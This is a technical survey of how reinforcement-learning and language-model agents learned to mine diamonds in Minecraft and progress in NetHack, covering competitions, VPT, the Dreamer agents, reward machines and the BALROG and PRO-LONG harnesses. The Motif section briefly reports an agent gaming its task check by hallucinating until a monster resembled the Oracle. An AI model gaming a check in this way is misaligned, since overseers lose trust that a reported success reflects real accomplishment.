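The competition took its name from *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of over 60 million moments of human play, each paired with the action the player took. At 20 moments a second, that is about 830 hours.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to find methods that need little practice. Each agent could take only 8 million steps in Minecraft during training, about 110 hours of play. The organisers retrained the finalists' programs from random weights, in a version of the game with different textures, so nobody could submit a network trained elsewhere.

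An entry's score was its average total item reward per game. An agent that collected everything up to the stone pickaxe and furnace in every game would score 99. Continuing through the iron pickaxe would raise its score to 547, and also getting the diamond would raise it to 1,571.

The 2019 winner, CDS, scored 61.61. It used a version of DQN that split the task into subtasks and mixed human examples into the agent's memory. No team got a diamond. The team mc_rl learned only from the recordings, without practicing in the game, and came second with 42.41 points. The team karolisram used reinforcement learning with no human data and came ninth with 7.87, less than the 11 points an agent earns by getting as far as a crafting table. But 8 million steps is very little practice for reinforcement learning, so this result is weak evidence of what it could achieve with more.

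In 2020 the organisers made hand-written rules much harder to use by converting the actions and inventory readings into lists of 64 numbers with no readable meaning (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021, *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*). They also provided four starter programs. Two that learned from the human recordings averaged 2.94 and 2.39 points, while Rainbow and another version of DQN, which learned from rewards, averaged 0.42 and 0.11. A log was worth one point, so Rainbow earned nothing in most of its games.

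*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers disqualified the original winner, which had scored 72.51 points, for breaking the rules. HelloWorld then moved into first place with 39.55 points.

For 2021 the organisers kept the restricted competition as a research track and added an "intro" track with almost no restrictions, where teams could write rules by hand and train for as long as they liked.

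| Competition | Limit on practice | Winner | Main method | Score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 million steps | CDS | DQN with subtasks and human examples | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 8 million steps | HelloWorld | A system that divides the task into subtasks | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research | 8 million steps | X3 | One policy that switches between others, plus imitation | 76.97 | None |
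| 2021, intro | None | WinOrGoHome | Reinforcement learning with hand-picked actions | 645.55 | In 21 of 100 games |

WinOrGoHome also entered the research track, where it relied on imitation and scored 22.97. In the intro track, it gave its agent 20 useful actions and more elaborate rewards, and trained it for 2.5 billion frames, about 310 times the research limit. The agent obtained diamonds, but the team changed all of these at once, so it's unclear which change mattered most. The result does show that PPO, a fairly standard algorithm, can learn the task once people have made the early steps much easier to find.

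X3 came second in the intro track with a mostly hand-written program. The program learned only how to chop trees, and it found a diamond in 10% of its games. Kanervisto and colleagues think this split made sense, because a single if-then rule can handle crafting, but a programmer can't easily write rules for spotting a tree and walking up to it.

### How VPT learns from video

OpenAI's researchers kept the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, so they had to deal with the one-in-10^18 log in some other way. People have posted a huge amount of *Minecraft* video online, but a video doesn't record which keys the player pressed. Video PreTraining (VPT) first works out the missing actions and then learns from them:

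1. **Record some players.** Contractors played the game while a program saved the screen, their key presses and their mouse movements. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
2. **Infer actions from video.** A network called an inverse dynamics model learned to look at 128 frames and name the action in each one. On recordings it hadn't trained on, it got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. **Label online video.** Searches found about 270,000 hours. The researchers filtered out other game modes and videos with logos or players' faces on the screen, which left about 70,000 hours for the model to label.
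4. **Imitate.** Behavioural cloning trained a second network, the foundation model, to predict each labelled action from the frames up to that point.
5. **Concentrate on the early game.** The researchers continued the cloning on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of new games.
6. **Practise.** Reinforcement learning then improved the network by rewarding it for items.

The second step needs far less data than the fourth because the inverse dynamics model also receives later frames. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly just pressed the E key. The foundation model doesn't receive later frames, so it has to predict what the player is about to do. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data, and they estimate that 100 hours of recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough.

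The foundation model trains to reduce

−log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t),

where a_t is the labelled action, o_1 to o_t are the frames so far and π is the probability the network gives that action. If the network gives it a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 5% the loss is 3.0. Early versions learned to stand around. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, and these networks often did nothing in 95%, so the researchers removed idle frames from the data.

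The finished foundation model could chop trees and make planks, and it built a crafting table 0.19 times an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It didn't make wooden tools. In tests with smaller datasets, models built crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

### Keeping the pretrained skills

The researchers ran the reinforcement learning in 10-minute games, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The network could lose useful skills before it was able to earn rewards with them. For example, it might have learned from videos how to use a furnace, but it couldn't earn a reward for that until it had learned to collect stone and iron.

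They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy,

ρ × KL(π_pt, π_θ).

Here π_pt is the pretrained policy, π_θ is the policy in training and ρ sets the size of the penalty. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_pt / π_θ) over the actions the pretrained policy would take. It is zero when the two policies agree. If the pretrained policy takes some action 10% of the time, the penalty grows without limit as the new policy's chance of taking it approaches zero, so the agent doesn't easily lose skills it learned in pretraining. ρ started at 0.2 and fell by 0.05% per round of training, to about 0.03 after 4,000 rounds, which left the agent freer to pursue rewards later.

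The resulting agent obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for contractors with the same goal. It obtained a diamond in almost 20% of games, compared with their 15%, but a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%, compared with their 12%. Earlier agents, using simplified controls, had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute games.

### The same rewards from random weights

Baker and colleagues then ran the same algorithm on a network with random weights. The game and the item rewards stayed the same, so a program could check every attempt as easily as before. The agent earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, an easy but inefficient method, and it never learned to collect logs reliably.

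| Starting policy | Drift penalty | Final reward | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost zero | Occasional sticks |
| Early-game model | No | Low | Crafting table |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and a furnace |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |

A rough calculation suggests why the starting policy mattered so much. At 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the foundation model would make about one table in every 32 games of 10 minutes. Each round of training had about 350 games, so the first round would produce around 11 tables, and the algorithm could make the actions that led to them more likely. The published rate is for a larger network playing longer games, so the true number may be quite different. The random network had practically no chance of producing the run of 60 attacks it needed. Pretraining on text later gave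 language models their first successes in a similar way.

The foundation model had the same problem at a later step. It learned to collect iron ore and build furnaces but never to smelt the ore, although smelting earned a reward. Baker and colleagues think the model's chance of smelting was too low, even when it had all the materials.

Starting reinforcement learning from the early-game model solved this. That model had trained on a subset of the same videos, and in tests before reinforcement learning it showed no new behaviour but used the foundation model's existing skills more often. So a fairly modest change in what a policy tends to do can apparently determine whether reinforcement learning gets past an item.

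Without the drift penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after about 100,000 games, even with the best of the five learning rates the researchers tried. It ended up obtaining only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items it could already obtain before reinforcement learning began. The network probably forgot the later skills while it was still being rewarded only for the early ones.

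The run with random weights also replaced the drift penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. This probably affects the comparison little, because a penalty for drifting away from a random policy would have had much the same effect. Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between almost nothing and a diamond pickaxe.

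Pretraining improves the network's vision as well as its behaviour, which is a more serious complication. A network with random weights can't recognise a tree, which may explain part of its disadvantage. The run without the drift penalty started with the same trained vision as the successful agent but still got no further than the crafting table, so good vision was probably not enough.

The comparison shows that, with ordinary controls, this algorithm and this much practice, the rewards were useless to a network that began by acting at random. Agents can still learn to mine diamonds from scratch under other conditions. WinOrGoHome had already used reinforcement learning successfully with simpler controls, and agents in the Dreamer series later learned to do it by practising in a learned simulator.

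Imitation alone didn't produce diamonds either. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested the early-game version of VPT without reinforcement learning in 1,000 hour-long games. It obtained sticks in 53% of them but got little further, apart from some stone and iron that it got by luck from explosions and treasure chests. Training against an automatic score turned those early skills into a policy that could find diamonds in 10 minutes.

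### Item rewards and computing power

VPT's rewards helped it a lot because they in effect contained a human plan for making a diamond pickaxe. OpenAI wrote that it rewarded each item in the sequence "to make this task tractable". The researchers worked backwards from the pickaxe, listed everything a player needs and gave the later items higher rewards. They also rewarded coal and torches because they expected these to be useful.

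The plan wasn't enough by itself, since the random network had it too. But Baker and colleagues report no run that rewarded only the diamond or the diamond pickaxe, so VPT doesn't show that pretraining can replace intermediate rewards. The early-game model could make only four of the simplest items at first, so with a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone, it would almost certainly have scored zero in every game and had nothing to learn from.

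VPT also needed far more computing power than the MineRL rules allowed. Cloning took about nine days on 720 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took another six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. The reinforcement learning covered about 27 years of play, 2,100 times as much as MineRL allowed. Human video made the first rewards reachable, but the agent still needed a lot of practice after that to reach a diamond.

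The method also depended on the popularity of *Minecraft*. The 70,000 hours of video showed people playing the same game, often from similar starting points and with the same early goals. VPT is therefore weak evidence about games that few people have filmed, or about tasks that nobody has yet done.

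## 2023–2026: Minecraft diamonds with learned world models

VPT needed tens of thousands of hours of human video before it could earn most of the rewards in *Minecraft*. DreamerV3, an agent from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, mined diamonds without human recordings. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues first reported this in a 2023 preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and published the peer-reviewed version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, in *Nature* in 2025. A successor, Dreamer 4, learned only from human recordings and never acted in the game during training. Both agents practise in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what follows an action.

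### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks. The world model predicts what will happen next, the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the actor chooses the actions. All three train while the agent plays:

1. **Play.** The actor plays the real game, and the program stores the last 5 million steps.
2. **Learn to predict.** The world model trains on random stretches of stored play. It compresses each screen into a short code, then predicts the next code, the reward and whether the game will continue. It also has to redraw the screen from the code, which forces the code to keep what the screen shows.
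3. **Imagine.** Starting from a stored moment, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts their results for about 15 steps. The real game isn't involved.
4. **Improve.** The actor and the critic train on these imagined sequences.

Fifteen steps are only three-quarters of a second in *Minecraft*, so the critic has to account for everything after that. The value of an imagined step t is

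R_t = r_t + γ × c_t × ((1 − λ) × v_{t+1} + λ × R_{t+1}).

Here r_t is the predicted reward, c_t is 1 if the game continues and 0 if it ends, and v_{t+1} is the critic's estimate for the next step. With λ at 0.95, the critic's estimate gets 5% of the weight and the imagined steps that follow get the rest. At the last imagined step, R is the critic's estimate.

The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 3,000 steps away for about 0.01%. A diamond many minutes away therefore gives the agent almost no incentive to chop a tree now, so the agent needs closer rewards.

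DreamerV3 learns a lot from each reward it finds. It trains on each stored step about 32 times, compared with about eight for DQN. If every replayed step starts one imagined sequence, the actor takes about 480 imagined actions for each real one. The world model also learns from play that earns no reward. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict rewards and values.

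But the world model is not a method of exploration. Its reward predictor initially predicts zero everywhere and must learn about rewards from real play. To encourage exploration, DreamerV3 uses a small entropy bonus that keeps the actor's choices varied, with no bonus for novelty. It also avoids magnifying very small returns, since random differences between them could outweigh the entropy bonus and make the actor settle on one behaviour too early. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, DreamerV3 did only about as well as other agents without a special exploration method.

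### The rewards and the changes to the game

DreamerV3 earned a reward once per episode for each of the 12 items used in the MineRL competitions, from the log to the diamond. Every item was worth 1 point, whereas the competitions gave more points for later ones. The agent also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health lost and gained 0.01 for each heart recovered.

The game itself was easier to control than the version VPT played:

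- Blocks broke faster than normal.
- The agent could craft an item with a single command.
- A press of the jump key lasted 200 milliseconds, because a single step was too short to trigger a jump.
- The agent received exact counts of the items it held, and of the most it had held so far, so it didn't have to read them from the screen.

The researchers also fixed a flaw in the MineRL environment that ended the game when the agent broke diamond ore, often before it picked up the diamond.

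Faster block breaking probably did the most to make the first reward, for collecting a log, easier to earn. Hafner and colleagues explain that an actor that chooses partly at random is unlikely to repeat one action long enough to break a block, and list the change as a limitation. Baker and colleagues had estimated that a random player with normal controls has a (1/2)^60 chance of getting a log. If a log took six hits instead of 60, the same calculation would give one in 64.

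The agent could earn at most 12 item rewards in up to 36,000 actions, so the reward was still zero at almost every step. But random play could reach the first reward, and most later rewards were only a short stage beyond the previous one. The long gap was between the iron pickaxe and the diamond, where the agent had to search underground without any reward along the way.

### How often DreamerV3 found a diamond

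In the first preprint, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. The first diamond came after 29 million steps. Only 50 episodes across all 40 runs produced a diamond, and six of those episodes were in the most successful run.

A 2024 revision of the preprint reports ten new runs with an improved algorithm. All ten found a diamond, but the agents could not mine diamonds reliably. By the end of training, they were finding one in only 0.4% of episodes. Episodes lasted up to 30 minutes, so that is as much as 125 hours of play per diamond.

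Hafner and colleagues tested three other methods on the same game, with the same rewards and number of steps. One was IMPALA, a policy-gradient method designed to run on many machines at once.

| Method | Average reward per episode, after 100 million steps | Runs that found a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.1 | All |
| IMPALA | 7.1 | None |
| Rainbow | 6.3 | None |
| PPO | 5.1 | None |

Some of the other agents got as far as the iron pickaxe, so the rewards and easier controls were enough for most of the sequence. DreamerV3's advantage mattered most in the last stage. The researchers had tuned IMPALA and Rainbow for *Minecraft* but ran DreamerV3 with the same settings as in over 150 other tasks, so special tuning doesn't explain its lead.

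The comparison is less even in computation, because PPO trained on each step three times, about a tenth as often as DreamerV3. PPO can also find diamonds with far more practice and some extra help, as WinOrGoHome showed in 2021. DreamerV3 is therefore good evidence that a world model reduces the practice an agent needs, but weaker evidence that other methods can't find diamonds.

Hafner and colleagues call it, to their knowledge, the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula", where a curriculum is a planned series of easier tasks. The agent started with no skills, but people had chosen the 12 items, and that list contains much of the plan for getting a diamond.

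Scientific American (2025), citing Hafner, reports that DreamerV3 needed about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes. The nine days may be computing time, since a full training run took 8.9 days on one graphics processor. During training, 64 copies of the game ran in parallel and covered about 58 days of play in total.

### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

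DreamerV3 could fail in *Minecraft* for weeks and lose only computing time, but a half-trained robot might break something, and someone would have to reset the room after each attempt. With such cases in mind, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 in 2025 without letting it act in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI's contractors had recorded for VPT, including their mouse and keyboard actions.

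The training had three stages:

1. **Build the simulator.** A network learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. In training, it received frames mixed with random noise and had to restore them. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes.
2. **Copy the players.** The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and used the events in the recordings to mark where a player completed one. The network learned to predict the player's actions for a given task, and also when a reward would come.
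3. **Practise in the simulator.** Reinforcement learning then improved the policy on imagined play, with the network's own predictions as the reward.

Each imagined sequence starts from a moment in a human game, so the agent can practise mining diamonds without first making an iron pickaxe and digging down to the right depth. Salimans and Chen's agent had a similar advantage in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

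Dreamer 4 scores an action by taking the return of the imagined sequence, R, and subtracting the predicted value, v. Training uses only the sign of the result, A = R − v. Actions with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Because the size of A has no effect, tasks with large rewards don't dominate training.

A penalty also keeps the policy close to the copied one. VPT's penalty, KL(π_pt, π_θ), mainly prevented forgetting. Dreamer 4 reverses the order to KL(π_θ, π_prior), which mainly discourages actions the copied policy would almost never take. That probably matters more in a learned simulator, which was trained only on human play and may predict badly when the agent acts differently.

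In a test, a person playing inside Dreamer 4's simulator completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in Oasis, the best rival simulator. But Dreamer 4's simulator uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play as context, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason.

### Dreamer 4's success at each item

The finished agents then played 1,000 hour-long games in the real *Minecraft*, using mouse and keyboard controls. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item. "Copying" means behavioural cloning. Gemma 3 is a Google model pretrained on text and images.

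| Item | VPT, copying only | Copying from random weights | Copying from Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
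| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | None | None | None | None | 0.7 |

Before any reinforcement learning, learning to predict video raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, more than starting from Gemma 3 did. Imagined practice then raised it to 29.0%, but made almost no difference to the early items, which the copied policy already obtained in nearly every game.

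Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 games, or 0.7%. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Imagined practice seems to have helped with the last stage itself, finding a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 did this in about 2.4% of the games in which it had made the pickaxe. At that rate, the copied policy would have found diamonds in about four of the 169 games in which it made an iron pickaxe, but it found none.

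During the test, Dreamer 4 also worked through a human-written list of 25 instructions, beginning with ten logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. Hafner and colleagues tested a version of the copied policy that had the same simulator training but no tasks or instructions. It made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% for the version with instructions. The instructions therefore mattered at least as much for making an iron pickaxe as learning to predict video.

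This complicates the comparison with VPT, which received no instructions. It is fairer to compare VPT with a policy that learned only by imitation, without tasks or a simulator. That policy made wooden pickaxes in 33.8% of games and VPT made none, so the contractors' recordings seem to have been better training data for this task than the larger set of online videos.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* also says that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure counts the 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI's searches found, but VPT trained on the roughly 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28. The VPT in the table is the version trained only to imitate human players. After reinforcement learning in the real game, VPT found diamonds in almost 20% of 10-minute games, a far higher rate than Dreamer 4 achieved in hour-long games.

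Dreamer 4's method may be more useful where real attempts are expensive. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that the cost of acting is now the main obstacle in fields such as robotics and laboratory science, where checking one result can take months. An agent could practice mostly in a world model and use real trials mainly to test itself and correct the model. The automatic score would then be partly a prediction, so the agent could learn behavior that succeeds only in the world model. In *Minecraft*, researchers can easily check for this by running the real game.

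### A reward for the diamond alone

DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 received rewards for earlier items, so neither shows what happens without those rewards. *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed et al., 2025) tested this in Craftium, a 3D world similar to *Minecraft*. The agent has to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, and the environment rewards only the diamond. PPO made very little progress.

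The researchers then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write a reward machine, which is a list of stages with a rule for moving from each stage to the next. GPT-4o used a description of the task and a picture of the game to write the stages, an instruction for each one and a short program to detect when the agent had completed it. The agent earned a reward for each completed stage, in addition to the reward for the diamond. With this help, PPO consistently completed the whole sequence.

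The diamond was equally easy to check in both cases, but a beginner could now earn rewards before reaching it. These intermediate rewards came from a model that had learned about such tasks elsewhere, so the experiment also shows that a person doesn't have to write them by hand.

The experiment was small, with results averaged over three runs, and it changed two things at once by giving the agent both extra rewards and the instruction for its current stage. Castanver and colleagues tested the two separately in a simpler grid world, where agents had to learn several tasks at once. Agents could learn from the rewards alone, while instructions without rewards gave only a weak signal. The combination worked best as the number of tasks grew.

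The same paper also compared reward machines with a curiosity bonus on three hard puzzles with keys and doors. DQN made no progress alone or with the curiosity bonus, and neither did a language model that played directly. DQN with a reward machine solved all three almost perfectly. Curiosity rewards an agent for anything unfamiliar, while a good list of stages rewards only what leads to the goal. But the list has to be right, and it might not be for a game that GPT-4o's training data didn't cover.

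### Agents that play through commands

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a language model to choose what to do in *Minecraft* and controls the character through MineFlayer, a programming tool for *Minecraft* bots, instead of pressing keys. According to Hafner and colleagues, Voyager gets about as far along the item sequence as DreamerV3, but MineFlayer gives it high-level actions that people engineered for this game.

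This makes Voyager's results hard to compare with keyboard-and-mouse play. If one command makes the character mine a block, the agent makes a single choice where VPT had to hold a button for 60 actions. Shorter sequences of choices are much easier to find by trial and error. A language model may also have learned the crafting recipes from online text, in which case it doesn't need to discover them. So Voyager is better evidence about planning with existing knowledge than about learning from a sparse reward. DreamerV3, which crafts items in one step, is somewhere between VPT and Voyager.

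### What replaced a lucky first diamond

DreamerV3 found its first diamonds partly by luck, but luck mattered only after it had the iron pickaxe. Easier controls and rewards for 11 earlier items got it that far, and its world model let it learn more from each reward it found. Dreamer 4 didn't need to find a diamond by luck because its training data included human players mining diamonds. In Craftium, GPT-4o listed intermediate stages, so PPO could start learning long before it reached the diamond.

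In these experiments, only ordinary PPO in Craftium had to learn from the diamond reward alone, and it failed. One algorithm's failure in one environment doesn't prove that the task is impossible without help, but every success relied on people, or on a model trained on human writing, for at least part of the route.

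## 2022–2026: NetHack after the competition

*Minecraft* agents earned their first rewards by learning from recordings of human play. In *NetHack*, researchers could record as many games as they liked of AutoAscend, the hand-written bot that won the 2021 competition, but the networks trained to copy it scored far lower than the bot. Later agents relied on language models, which had already learned a lot about *NetHack* from text. By 2026 these agents were reaching much deeper levels of the dungeon, but even their best games ended well short of a win.

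### Copying AutoAscend

The NetHack Learning Dataset, released in 2022, includes 109,545 games played by the AutoAscend bot, or about 3.5 billion steps. Piterbarg and colleagues wanted to learn why neural agents had done so much worse than hand-written ones. The recordings showed which keys the bot pressed, but not which strategy, such as fighting or exploring, it was following when it pressed them. So the team changed the bot's code to record the strategy as well, and collected another 3.2 billion steps.

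They then trained several networks on these games by behavioural cloning. The simplest was an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, which predicted the bot's next key directly. A second version predicted the bot's current strategy, then predicted the key using a small network specific to that strategy. Two more versions added a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In further runs, they combined cloning with reinforcement learning, so the networks also learned from playing the game themselves.

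| Network | Average score, copying only | Average score, copying and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with strategies | 931 | 1,551 |
| LSTM and transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| LSTM and transformer with strategies | 1,151 | 1,346 |
| AutoAscend itself | 8,556 | – |

Learning the strategies raised the plain LSTM's score by about 40%. Enlarging the network without them didn't help, so the gain came from the extra information. But the strategies made a transformer slightly worse at copying. The best network reached 18% of AutoAscend's score.

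More recordings would probably not have closed the gap. Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 100,000 games, and the average score levelled off at around 1,000 points. A transformer version with 99 million parameters also did worse than one with 51 million. But each network trained for only 48 hours on a single graphics processor, a tiny fraction of the computation used for VPT's cloning, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much larger effort would achieve.

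Exploration can't explain the gap, because copying doesn't depend on finding reward. Hidden information may explain part of it. When AutoAscend walks back for an item it has recorded, the current screen doesn't show why. The transformer did much worse without the LSTM's longer memory, which fits this explanation. Small errors also add up, because a network that makes a mistake can end up in a situation AutoAscend never got into, which the recordings don't show how to recover from.

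### Forgetting the deeper levels

Practice in the game should teach a cloned network to recover from mistakes, but it can also erase skills the network has already learned. Every game starts at the top of the dungeon, so the network spends its early practice almost entirely on easy levels. By the time it reaches the deeper levels, it may have lost the skills it copied for playing them.

Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues showed in 2024 that such forgetting is common when researchers use reinforcement learning to fine-tune a network that already has useful skills. In their experiments on *NetHack* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, standard techniques for preserving old skills, such as a drift penalty like VPT's, greatly reduced the forgetting. With these techniques, their *NetHack* agent scored over 10,000 points as a human monk, about twice the previous best for a neural network. The monk is one of the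 stronger characters, so this score isn't comparable with the averages in the table, which cover all characters.

### Motif uses a language model as a judge

Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues presented in 2023, took its guidance from a language model that never played the game. The researchers showed Llama 2, a model from Meta, pairs of the short messages that *NetHack* prints during play, and asked which one it preferred. They then trained a smaller network to give each message a number, r, that reproduces these preferences. In the usual formula for this,

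P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)),

so if message a has a value one higher than message b, the model should prefer it about 73% of the time. These numbers became an intrinsic reward. A novelty bonus treats any unfamiliar message as good, while Motif favours messages that sound like progress to a model that has read about the game.

An agent trained only on an intrinsic reward derived from Llama 2's opinions achieved a higher in-game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score was perfectly checkable, but Llama 2's opinions were a more useful training signal for an agent new to the game. Training on both rewards also brought progress on tasks where agents without demonstrations had made none.

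One of those tasks was to find the Oracle, and the agent exploited a flaw in the test. The program counted the task as done when the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the character. In *NetHack*, a hallucinating character sees each monster as a randomly chosen one, so the agent learned to make itself hallucinate so that another monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The test was automatic and instant, but it failed Wei's requirement that the result track the quality of the solution.

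### What BALROG's percentages mean

*BALROG* tests how well language models play NetHack without any training on the game. At each step, the model receives a text description, a map made of keyboard characters, and its 16 most recent observations, then names an action.

The in-game score is a poor guide to progress, so BALROG's researchers built a new measure from recorded human games. For each dungeon level, they worked out what share of the games that reached it ended in a win. They did the same for each experience level, which rises as a character kills monsters. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the measure covers dungeon levels 1 to 50 and experience levels 1 to 30. An agent that reaches dungeon level d and experience level x gets the higher of the two shares:

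progression = max(P(win | d), P(win | x)).

The starting levels count as 0% and ascension as 100%.

Suppose 1,000 human games reached a certain dungeon level and 250 of them ended in a win. An agent that reaches this level scores 25%, even if it dies on the next turn. It hasn't completed a quarter of the game, and its own chance of winning may be close to zero. A human who gets that far has usually spent thousands of turns building a character that can survive there, while an agent can run down the stairs with a weak one. Since only the higher share counts, an agent can score well on depth alone.

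The 2024 results were very low even on this scale. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, averaging 1.57% over five games, and seven of the 13 models scored zero. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best single game, reaching dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its five-game average was 0.48%, apparently all from that game, which would therefore have scored about 2.4%.

Newer models have done much better with the same kind of agent. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best game released on BALROG's leaderboard scored 20.61%. It was the best of five games played by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

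### Ready-made skills

Researchers also tried to help language models by giving them better controls. The January 2026 blog post *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* (Kenny, 2026) described Glyphbox, a new harness for the game. It gives the model commands for finding a path and exploring automatically, and a way to keep notes. Fox and colleagues report that the best of 37 games with GPT-5.2 reached 12.56%. Glyphbox changed both the controls and the memory, so this result doesn't show how much either one helped.

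In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested the controls separately. Their CodeHack library contains 78 *NetHack* skills, each a hand-written Python procedure. When a model chooses a skill such as "explore" or "fight_melee", the procedure issues the individual commands. It returns control to the model when it finishes or when something unexpected happens, such as an injury. All agents received the same inventory tracking and map memory, and only the available actions differed.

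| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Skills | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progression | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 | 2.79 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

Using skills instead of single commands nearly tripled progression and cut the cost by 86%, mostly because the model had to make far fewer decisions. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of games with skills and 3% with single commands.

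The skill library doesn't cover every situation, so keeping the single commands available can help. In one game, GPT-5 was in a closed vault and a guard told it to drop its gold, but the library had no skill for dropping gold. After several failed attempts with other skills, the model used single commands to drop the gold, followed the guard's corridor out and went back to exploring.

Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 4B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for increases in the game's score. After the same number of training updates, the models with skills had gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels as those with single commands. This comparison favours skills in one respect, because each update covered the same number of decisions. A single decision to use a skill can carry out many commands, so the models with skills could see more of the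 game.

The advantage also looks much smaller on BALROG's scale. Progression rose by an average of 2.4 percentage points with skills and 1.5 with single commands, a ratio of about 1.5. Models using single commands barely got past the first dungeon level, so most of their progression probably came from gaining experience there.

Still, skills make it easier to find a reward by chance. In the 40-step corridor, each step is a choice between two actions. Suppose each choice were instead between two five-step skills. A random learner would then need eight correct choices instead of 40. It would succeed about once in 256 attempts instead of once in a trillion, because the people who wrote the skills had already done the rest of the search.

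Imitation helped here too. The researchers recorded 1,024 games by a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, and trained the small models to imitate them before reinforcement learning. With this step, Qwen's final progression rose from 4.36% to 5.25%, and it reached dungeon level 5.9 on average and scored 1,016 points. In Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, AutoAscend averaged only dungeon level 3.1 but scored 8,556. The two tests differed in several ways, but the contrast illustrates why depth alone doesn't make a strong player.

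### A searchable record of earlier games

Fox and colleagues improved the agent's memory instead. Their harness, PRO-LONG, records every observation and action in full in a text file. The language model runs as a coding agent, so it can search the file with ordinary commands or write a short program to analyse it. For example, it can collect the positions of all the stairs it has seen, or compare its health before and after a fight.

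The researchers had each agent play a series of five games from the same seed, the number *NetHack* uses to generate its random dungeon. The log carried over from game to game. A comparison agent had the same tools and could save its own notes, but had no automatic log.

The log made only a modest difference in the first game but a large one over five games. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the best game in each series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. Several agents with the log scored below 5% in their first game or two and later reached 20% to 40%. The agents without the log also had five chances at a lucky game, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

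| Agent | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG's agent, 2024 | o1-preview | 1.57%, average of five games |
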